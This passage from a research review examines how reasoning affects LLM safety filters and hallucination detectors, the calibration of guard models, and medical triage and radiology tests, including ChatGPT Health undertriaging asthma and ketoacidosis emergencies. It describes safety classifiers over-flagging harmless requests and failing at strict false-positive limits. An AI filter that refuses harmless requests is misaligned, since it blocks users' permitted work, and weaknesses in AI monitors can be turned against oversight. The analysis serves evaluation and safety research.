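| Llama-3-8B, trained as a filter | Safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | Safety | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| Lynx-8B, trained as a detector | Hallucination | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
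| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Across all models and both tasks, reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of 19 comparisons and lowered average recall at the 1% limit in all 19. In the service with a million messages, the trained Llama filter would catch 1,380 of the 10,000 harmful messages with reasoning and 4,000 without it, while blocking the same number of harmless messages either way. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the filter with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items but flagged 15.3% of harmless ones.

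The effect of reasoning depends on the false positive limit. At a limit of 5%, the trained Llama filter's recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. Lynx-8B did better without reasoning at stricter limits, but at 5% its recall was slightly higher with reasoning (60.5%) than without (59.0%), and at 15% reasoning was clearly better. The effect also varies by test set. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, even at the 1% limit.

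The trained safety filter's accuracy gain from reasoning may be largely due to where the threshold lies. Its average AUROC was 0.855 with reasoning and 0.884 without, so the direct scores ranked the items better overall. On a moderation test set from OpenAI, the direct scores had an AUROC of 0.950 but an accuracy of only 66.6%, which suggests that 0.5 was the wrong threshold. An operator who sets the threshold using past cases could probably recover much of the lost accuracy without having the filter write out its reasoning.

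### How the probability rises during reasoning

Chegini and colleagues traced the effect in Llama-3-8B, without the extra training, using a harmless request for a one-minute YouTube script about making money with AI tools. They cut off the model's reasoning after each token, added the start of the reply and measured the probability of "Unsafe".

1. Before any reasoning, the probability was 9%.
2. The model wrote that the request seemed to promote a creative project and could be educational. By the end of that sentence, the probability was close to 0.
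3. The next word was "However", which alone raised it to 37%.
4. The model then wrote that the request lacked context and might not discuss online safety. The probability swung up and down, at one point reaching 91%.
5. The model added that making money might attract people who are vulnerable to scams. At the word "vulnerable", the probability reached 99%, and it stayed at 95% or more until the end.

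The reasoning ended by concluding that some users might be exposed to unsafe or misleading content. It had added possible harms but no new facts about the request. Even so, a model that has just written a paragraph about scams is likely to write "Unsafe" next.

The average probability of an "unsafe" label over many false alarms showed the same steady rise in several models, including the trained filter. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers averaged only over harmless items that the model ended up labelling unsafe. The probability for those items had to finish above 50%, so some rise was likely regardless of the reasoning. The curves do show that the false alarms ended with probabilities close to 100%. After reasoning, most of the trained filter's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whereas many of its direct scores, including wrong ones, were between 0.3 and 0.7.

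Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the items, so extreme scores alone cannot lower it. It falls only if some harmless items come to rank above harmful ones near the top. This happened on a large scale in the trained filter. On one set of chatbot responses, the filter caught 97.4% of the harmful ones at the usual threshold but none when false positives were limited to 1%, so more than 1% of the harmless responses scored at least as high as every harmful one. Raising the temperature cannot fix this because it does not change the order.

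Reasoning can also reduce the number of false alarms without removing those with the highest scores. Without reasoning, the untrained Llama-3-8B flagged 1,095 harmless items in the safety tests. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and flagged 63 new ones, reducing the total to 453. But its recall at the 1% limit fell slightly, from 31.8% to 29.5%, because that figure depends on the highest-scoring harmless items.

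For the published version, Chegini and colleagues (2026) checked two other explanations. The exact label words made little difference. With "safe" and "unsafe" in lower case, Qwen2.5-32B's recall on a set of real chatbot prompts was still 40.6% with reasoning and 54.1% without. To test whether one-sided reasoning was the problem, they also made Llama-3-8B list reasons for both labels before choosing. On one test set, this raised recall from 15.9% to about 21%, still less than half the 44.0% it reached when it gave the label directly.

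A stricter instruction to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain helped more. It raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning on the chatbot prompts from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct labels were still better overall.

### Stated confidence and combined scores

An operator without access to token probabilities might prompt the filter for a confidence score instead. Chegini and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B, prompting it for a label and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

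| Source of the score | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

The token probability figures differ from those for the same model in the earlier table because the prompt is different. Stated confidence did worse in both conditions, and on several test sets its recall was zero. Yet the two scores ranked items similarly, with average rank correlations above 0.8. Stated confidence probably did worse because models use only a few round numbers. If a model labels 3% of harmless messages unsafe with its highest confidence figure, any threshold that flags something flags at least those 3%, so flagging less than 1% of harmless messages requires flagging nothing.

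Averaging the token probabilities produced with and without reasoning can combine the strengths of both. Suppose a harmless message scores 0.30 without reasoning and 0.99 with it, while a harmful one scores 0.80 and 0.97. The scores with reasoning rank the harmless message as more harmful, but the averages, 0.645 and 0.885, rank the two correctly. This works only if the two scores are wrong on different messages.

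Averaging the score a model gives after written reasoning with the score it gives directly seems to help in hallucination detection. QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit was 39.2% with reasoning, 51.8% without it and 58.0% with the average, which also had the highest accuracy. The benefit was much smaller in safety classification. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average had a recall of 33.0%, below the direct score's 36.1%, though its accuracy was slightly higher than that of either score alone. The average had higher recall than the direct score in three of the five general models, but never by much more than one percentage point. A safety filter that used the average would therefore have to generate reasoning for every message but would catch hardly any more harmful ones at the 1% limit.

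Writing out reasoning slows a filter considerably, which matters especially when it has to check a response while the chatbot is still writing it. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a filter for text and images that gives only a probability. On responses, it had an average F1 score of 77.3, compared with 76.6 for a filter that writes out its reasoning, and it was about 150 times faster. The reasoning filter did better on prompts, at 78.7 against 75.9, mainly because of the images. The two filters use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na also had the reasoning filter write new reasoning for the same items, which changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text, so checking whether repeated samples agree would probably reveal few of its mistakes.

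Other developers replace the written reasoning with a few internal calculation steps that produce no text. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that this cut reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167. This saves time, but false alarms can still exceed the limit. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its filter missed 4.5% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 4.0% of the harmless ones in XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words.

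### Why reasoning models can still be better calibrated

These results seem to conflict with evidence that reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 cases. On trivia questions, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version, although their accuracy was almost the same.

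Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, and on this measure their results agree with those of the filter experiment. In that experiment, reasoning raised the recall of stated confidence from 10.0% to 15.5% but lowered that of token probability. A model's stated confidence can reflect doubts in its reasoning, whereas the probability of a label after a written conclusion mostly reflects that conclusion. When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages where a model explored alternatives or backtracked, its ECE on the trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as without reasoning.

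The choice of metric also matters, because ECE averages over all the answers, whereas recall at the 1% limit depends on the few harmless items with the highest scores. For example, a filter tested on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages might give 4,900 harmful and 100 harmless messages a 0.98 probability of being unsafe, and give the rest 0.02. It would be perfectly calibrated and 98% accurate. But flagging the high-scoring group would mean flagging 2% of the harmless messages, so its recall at the 1% limit would be zero.

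The tasks also differ, because a model can check a trivia answer against other facts it has learned, while a safety label depends on a policy, and a model can nearly always produce some way a request might cause harm. This could explain why reasoning leads to confident false alarms, but neither study tested it. Reasoning models were also better calibrated in the life-expectancy test, but that test used stated confidence and ECE, so it does not show that a reasoning filter would do well at a 1% limit.

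### Calibration across safety filters

Filters that give a label without reasoning are often badly calibrated too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the token probabilities of nine filters on public test sets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Several filters gave most of their labels with 90% to 100% confidence.

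The filters' calibration differed greatly between test sets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, and the original Llama Guard's ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%. Rescaling the probabilities helped only partly, and a correction that improved one filter's calibration could worsen another's.

WildGuard's results on disguised harmful requests suggest that underconfidence is also a problem. The classifier had an F1 score of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. That F1 score requires an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The rest must come from underconfidence, where labels were right more often than their probabilities implied.

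Some filters also let the prompt affect how they classify the response. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a blank response, which should always be classified as safe. The model assigned "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found a similar problem when they attached the same safe responses to safe and unsafe prompts. The share of responses labelled unsafe was 31 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts for WildGuard and 42 points higher for Qwen3Guard.

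Lek and colleagues tried to prevent this with a filter, LLaDA-Guard, that turns the usual question around. Instead of predicting a label from a message, it measures how well each label predicts the message. It is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The filter hides 15% of the message's tokens and calculates how probable the hidden tokens are if the label is "unsafe" and if it is "safe". It repeats this for three random selections of tokens and averages the results. The score is

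s = log P(message | unsafe) − log P(message | safe),

and the probability that the message is unsafe is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the filter judges a response, the prompt stays visible under both labels, so only the words of the response contribute directly to the score. Changing from a safe to an unsafe prompt raised the share of safe responses it labelled unsafe by only 6 points.

The table compares it with four conventional filters. The ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a filter ranks harmful items above harmless ones, with 100 as the maximum. The last column gives the false positive rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

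| Filter | Ranking score | F1 | ECE | False alarms on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 | 0.088 | 12.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 | 0.095 | 5.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 | 0.109 | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 75.8 | 0.127 | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 0.138 | 19.8% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of the 13 filters tested, at 0.0875, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven test sets. Qwen3Guard ranked messages best but made more errors with over 90% confidence, which a person reviewing only uncertain cases would not see. Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated than WildGuard here, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite on their own test sets. An operator therefore cannot use published averages to choose the best-calibrated filter for a particular service.

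LLaDA-Guard's better calibration may also come partly from its underlying model or training data, not just its method. Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label directly, which lowered its average ranking score on five test sets from 91.6 to 88.9, but they did not compare the calibration of the two versions.

None of the five filters comes close to a 1% false positive rate on the harmless prompts that look dangerous, though ordinary traffic contains fewer of these. Ordinary traffic also contains a smaller share of harmful messages than the training data. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that half of all messages are unsafe, as in its training examples, so a score of 2 gives a 0.88 probability that a message is unsafe. If only 1% of messages are unsafe, the same score means a probability of about 0.07. A filter that is well calibrated on a balanced test would therefore be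 severely overconfident about the messages it flags in live use.

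## Medical triage and radiology cases written by experts

Emergencies are rare among people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms, just as harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic. To get enough emergencies for a test, researchers often write vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients, and have doctors agree on the correct urgency level. They can then change one detail, such as the patient's sex, and give a model the otherwise identical case. The results depend on which cases the experts choose, how they label them, and how the researchers turn a model's reply into a label.

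### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing it while it ran on a GPT-5-mini model. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which combined the patient's race and sex with the presence or absence of a misleading comment (such as a friend's reassurance) and an obstacle to care (such as poor insurance), for a total of 960 responses.

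The prompt required a short explanation, then one of four letters, then a confidence percentage. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Three doctors on the research team independently chose the correct level using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct level.

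| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B, within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D, emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient in 33 of the 64 emergency responses, each time by choosing C. Of these errors, 28 involved asthma attacks and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that mostly affects people with diabetes. The error rate received wide press coverage, but the 64 responses came from only four vignettes about these two conditions, so they are much weaker evidence than responses about 64 different patients would be.

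Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. Girish Nadkarni, who worked on the study, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot recognised textbook cases but in more complicated ones often misjudged how long a patient could wait.

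The paper describes accuracy as an inverted U, lowest for the least and most urgent cases. The drop at the urgent end depends on leaving out the textbook cases. With them included, accuracy for emergencies is 83%, higher than the 77% for level C. The drop therefore applies to patients whose condition may be getting worse, and perhaps only to the two conditions tested, but not to emergencies in general.

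Laboratory results and other findings improved ChatGPT Health's triage most for patients who could stay at home. It sent 95% of these patients to a doctor unnecessarily when it had only their symptoms, and 34% when it also had findings. Findings did not help with emergencies. ChatGPT Health undertriaged 56% of emergencies with findings and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Misleading comments from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in the cases with two acceptable levels. Nearly all of these changes stayed within the acceptable range, and only 21 of the 40 changes overall were towards less urgent care. The comments had no significant effect on undertriage in the cases with one correct level. Race and sex had no significant effect either, although the study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

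### Explanations that mention the warning sign

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In one version, blood tests showed a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring and may soon be unable to breathe adequately.

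In one explanation, ChatGPT Health called the carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. In others, it pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not using the neck muscles to breathe. These facts were correct, but it gave them too much weight. A nurse who checked only whether the explanation mentioned the important findings would have found nothing missing.

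Explanations for ketoacidosis had the same problem. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* quotes replies that identified early or mild ketoacidosis but recommended a doctor within 24–48 hours, although the condition is an emergency by definition. Several called normal potassium or kidney results reassuring. Some of these replies also warned that ketoacidosis can get worse, but so did replies that correctly recommended the emergency department, so the warning did not show whether the recommendation was right.

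ChatGPT Health made all five of its ketoacidosis errors in the version with laboratory results. It got all 16 variants right when given symptoms alone. The normal results may have led the model to treat the case as less urgent, although one vignette is not enough to establish this.

These are selected examples, and nobody rated how well the explanations were written. They show that a clear and mostly accurate explanation can accompany a dangerous label, but not whether the wrong replies were as well written as the right ones. The prompt also included a request for a confidence percentage, but the paper does not compare those percentages with accuracy.

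### Inconsistent crisis messages

ChatGPT can display a banner linking to a US suicide and crisis helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for the banner in seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. They again wrote each scenario with and without findings, which made 14 vignettes, and tested each vignette in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes and in 41 of the 224 responses.

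One patient was a 27-year-old man who had thought about a specific method of suicide. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which do not make suicide less likely. Findings had the opposite effect for a patient whose antidepressants had failed. The banner appeared in 7 of 16 responses without them and in all 16 with them.

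The paper also argues, on weak evidence, that the banner was less likely to appear for patients at higher risk. According to the supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 responses to those with active thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. The finding that the banner appeared inconsistently is well supported, and it means that users cannot take the absence of a banner as a sign that a situation is not serious.

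A reply without the banner can still contain good crisis advice, but chatbots often leave out parts of that advice too. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports complete crisis advice in 12 of 30 responses from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

### The same cases with and without a forced letter

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect typical health conversations in ChatGPT. The prompt instructed the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such instructions affect the result. They tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they did not have access to ChatGPT Health.

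In their first experiment, they used their own asthma case and changed only the answer format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in free text, all three recommended it in all 25 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in every run with either format.

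Across 17 cases, five models scored 70.1% with patient-style messages and free text, and 63.6% with the exam-style prompt. An earlier version of the paper, which contained only this experiment, concluded that natural conversation rescues triage performance. The current version no longer claims that this holds generally, because a second experiment on the original vignettes gave a different result.

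For the second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models on the basic variant of all 60 original vignettes in four formats. A language model rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the new versions, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content. Two other language models converted the free-text answers into letters. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes.

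| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all cases | Undertriage, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Across all cases, the format changed accuracy by only a few points. Patient-style wording with free text scored slightly lower than the original prompt, and the same wording with a forced letter scored highest. For emergencies, however, the undertriage rate was three times as high with the worst format as with the best. A benchmark's overall accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while its most important figure changes greatly.

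The effect also depended on the model. Compared with the original prompt, patient-style wording with free text lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 9.2 points, raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.8 points and left Gemini 3.1 Pro's unchanged. Adding a longer instruction to reason like an experienced clinician raised GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the patient-style cases from 74.2% in free text to 90.0%. The same instruction lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 80.8% to 66.7%, though this was a single run.

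### Turning advice into a label

The free-text replies to the emergency cases were more cautious than the 50% undertriage rate suggests. Every free-text reply that counted as undertriage had recommended care on the same day. When a patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis without test results, a typical reply advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no level for same-day care, and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice, so they usually chose C, which allows a wait of up to 48 hours.

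The published counts can differ widely between judges scoring the same replies. Six models gave free-text answers to the symptom-only ketoacidosis case in its original wording. One judge labelled one of the six replies D, and the other labelled five D. Across all four emergency vignettes in this format, the undertriage rate was 46% according to one judge and 25% according to the other.

Human reviewers also need a rule for conditional advice. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, reviewers scored the recommendation that applied to the symptoms in the patient's question and ignored advice that depended on findings the patient had not mentioned. This makes scoring more consistent but discards part of the advice. Under the typical reply above, a patient who cannot measure ketones should go to the emergency department, but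 reviewers following this rule could assign that reply a lower triage level.

Scoring cannot explain the original 33 errors, because ChatGPT Health chose those letters itself, with the definitions in the prompt. Having to choose a letter might explain them if the model would have recommended emergency care in its own words. The first asthma experiment supports this idea, but the original asthma case does not. In the symptoms-only version of that case, the six models chose D in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and neither judge rated any of their 12 free-text replies as D.

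The original prompt does not cause every model to make the error, either. GPT-5.2 chose D for all 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma case and all 16 of the corresponding ketoacidosis case. ChatGPT Health chose D for 1 asthma variant and all 16 ketoacidosis variants, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for 7 and 9, respectively. Claude chose D for all eight ketoacidosis variants without the misleading comment but for only one of the eight with it. Both the model and the format therefore affect the undertriage rate.

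The two papers leave open whether the answer format changes a model's advice or only how that advice is labelled. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a new response for each format, so a model that chose D as a letter and wrote "today" in prose may have made two different recommendations. It would help separate the two effects to have several doctors label the same written replies and to ask each model to convert its own finished reply into a letter.

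Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. The three doctors in the original study labelled it an emergency based on asthma guidelines, but the doctor who checked the replies for the replication disagreed. If C were acceptable for asthma, the original undertriage rate would be 5 out of 32, or 16%. One doctor's opinion is not enough to overturn a label based on guidelines, but a headline figure should not depend so heavily on one disputed case. The same doctor reviewed 15 other contested replies and judged the appropriate level to be within the benchmark's accepted range for only 6.

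Finally, neither study let the patient reply. About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked at least one question. Follow-up questions could reveal the missing fact that makes a case an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would do worse, because they give less complete information than a doctor's vignette. Both could be true. A test with scripted patient answers would show whether the models' questions lead to the right label, but finding out what happens in practice requires studies of real users and patients.

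### Harmful wrong answers in radiology

Multiple-choice questions remove the need to interpret prose, and they let experts decide in advance which mistakes would be harmful. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 written radiology questions with 865 answer options. A radiologist marked 289 options as high-risk because acting on them could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. A stricter mark, "unsafe", applied to 85 options that directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

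The researchers tested 34 models with downloadable weights, from small ones to DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large 3, and told them to reply with only a letter. They repeated the questions with different kinds of supporting text:

- Clean evidence was a short explanation of why the correct answer was correct, which the radiologist wrote knowing the answer. It did not give the option's letter.
- Conflicting evidence was the same explanation with one distracting sentence added.
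- Standard retrieval supplied text from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
- Multi-step retrieval searched Radiopaedia for material on each option and combined it into a report.
- Maximum context filled the model's input with as much retrieved text as would fit.

| Supporting text | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of all errors | Confident harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
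| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting evidence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence had by far the largest effect, but no hospital could use it, because its writer must already know the answer. Its effect shows how well the models can use a nearly ideal explanation. Real retrieval gave a much smaller improvement. Wind and colleagues also report that the type of supporting text explained far more of the variation in errors than the model family did. That comparison includes the two kinds of text written by someone who knew the answer, so it is little help in deciding whether a hospital should spend money on a better search system or a better model.

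Safety and accuracy mostly moved together, although the paper's title states that they diverge. The share of errors that were high-risk, calculated from the published averages, stayed between 40% and 47%. About 43% of all the wrong options were high-risk, so the models made high-risk errors about as often as they would by picking wrong options at random. The clearest divergence was between the two retrieval methods. Multi-step retrieval was 2.1 points more accurate than standard retrieval, but it led to slightly more high-risk errors and a clear increase in the number of confident harmful ones.

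Confidence in this study is a form of sampling agreement. Most models answered each question 20 times, and the researchers calculated

confidence = 1 − H / log(K + 1), with H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of runs that gave answer a and K is the number of options. The extra 1 allows for replies with no valid answer. If all 20 runs agree, confidence is 1. On a question with four options, it is 0.88 if 19 runs agree, and still 0.57 if the runs split evenly between two answers. The figure is therefore not a probability of being right, and comparing it with accuracy would not measure calibration.

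Without supporting text, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk wrong answers. A high-risk mistake was therefore typically about as stable as an answer a model gives in 19 of 20 runs. With clean evidence, the averages were 98.5% and 85.4%. Clean evidence made high-risk mistakes much rarer, but the rest were still stable.

Wind and colleagues conclude that the gap is too small for confidence to serve as a filter. The averages alone don't show this, because if every correct answer had a confidence of 95% and every harmful one 88%, a threshold between them would separate the two perfectly. The harmful errors with a confidence of at least 0.80 are better evidence. Without supporting text, they made up 8.0% of answers, and all high-risk errors made up 12.0%, so a threshold of 0.80 would miss roughly two thirds of the dangerous mistakes. With multi-step retrieval,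 it would miss more than three quarters. One possible reason is that every run received the same report, so a misleading report could push all of them towards the same wrong answer.

Asking several models does not solve this problem, because they often make the same mistakes. On 15 of the 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk wrong answer, and on one question 33 did. The researchers also combined Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 by majority vote. With standard retrieval, the vote was right on 87% of questions. On 9%, all three models chose the same wrong option, so a doctor who trusted unanimous answers would have accepted most of the group's mistakes.

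The rates of harm depend on one radiologist's judgement. A second radiologist, who could not see the original marks, agreed on whether an option was high-risk in only 59.8% of cases and tended to mark more options as high-risk. The comparisons between conditions are probably more reliable than the rates, since the same marks apply to every condition. The study involved no images. Its dangerous answers were single letters without written explanations, so a model can be consistently and harmfully wrong without fluent text to make the mistake persuasive.

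### Stated confidence on medical questions

A hospital may prefer to ask the model for a confidence figure, which takes one extra question instead of 20 runs. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. GPT-5 was the most accurate of six models, at 91.1%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate, at 90.4%, but had an ECE of 0.094 because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.060, with an accuracy of 88.6%. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, 0.127.

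These results may be better than the models would achieve in an ordinary chat, because the researchers put each answer into a new prompt and asked about "the proposed answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are less overconfident when an answer is not presented as their own.

Averaged over the models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance alone can produce an ECE of several hundredths, so the models may have been almost perfectly calibrated on skin questions. The higher figure is harder to attribute to chance, especially because the models were consistently overconfident in that specialty. An ECE of 0.10 does not necessarily mean that at least one in ten recommendations is confidently wrong, although the paper suggests it does. A model that is always right and always reports 90%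 confidence also has an ECE of 0.10.

Stated confidence can be useless when the scale has few levels. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots undertriaged. Because almost all the ratings were high, staff could hardly use them to choose which cases to check. The result does not mean that the chatbots were especially sure of their dangerous mistakes, since all 23 ratings would be high about 35% of the time even if ratings had nothing to do with accuracy.

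Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, found a similar problem with written answers. They generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports, and had three now-old models, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer them and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched a panel of radiologists' grades for 90.5% of a sample. The answers were accurate for 98.1% of questions about the meaning of a term, but for only 82.3% of questions about how certain a diagnosis was.

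Confidence had almost no correlation with the grades, at 0.124 or less. Of the 146 answers with clinically significant errors, 129 (88.4%) had a confidence of at least 8, but GPT-4o mini accounted for 113 of those errors. Claude made 26 clinically significant errors, 16 of them with high confidence. The published rates imply that only about 3% to 4% of all Claude's answers had a confidence below 8, yet these included the other 10 errors. Rechecking those answers would have caught more than a third of Claude's clinically significant errors. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few errors, but it shows that low confidence can be a useful warning even when the overall correlation is near zero.

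Shin and colleagues attribute part of the danger to a "fluency-reasoning gap", in which a professional tone masks mistakes. Their examples fit this description, but they did not score the answers for fluency, so they could not test whether the wrong answers were as fluent as the right ones.

Stated confidence is most useful if it falls when a model cannot know the answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 500 medical exam questions. They first added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed, which they regard as a failure to recognise uncertainty. However, the warnings removed no information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed either. GPT-5, for example, answered 82.8% of questions correctly without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, so a well-calibrated model had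 little reason to become less confident.

They then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option in only 19.2% of cases, although it had been well calibrated on the normal questions. GPT-4o chose it in 38.2% and LLaMA-3-8B in 15.6%. The wording may explain some of these failures. The questions still contained all their clinical details, so a model able to answer the original question could reasonably reject "insufficient information" and pick the closest remaining option.

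GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence was a better warning of wrong answers. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the normal questions to 69% on those with no right option, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. If a hospital sent every answer with a confidence of 80% or less to a doctor, it would catch about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers on the questions with no right option and 31% of GPT-4o's. It would also send the doctor many of GPT-5's correct answers on normal questions, because GPT-5's average confidence on those was barely above 80%.

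## Tests on real hospital, cyber-security and road-crash records

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on invented patients, whose descriptions included the facts their writers thought important. Real records omit facts, include irrelevant ones and cover many more minor problems than emergencies. They are a better guide to how a model would perform at work, but the correct label is often less certain. A label may be one doctor's quick decision or a code a police officer entered on a form, so a model that disagrees with it is not always wrong. Most of these tests are also retrospective, meaning researchers ran the models on old cases and nobody acted on the answers.

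### Emergency patients in Greece and France

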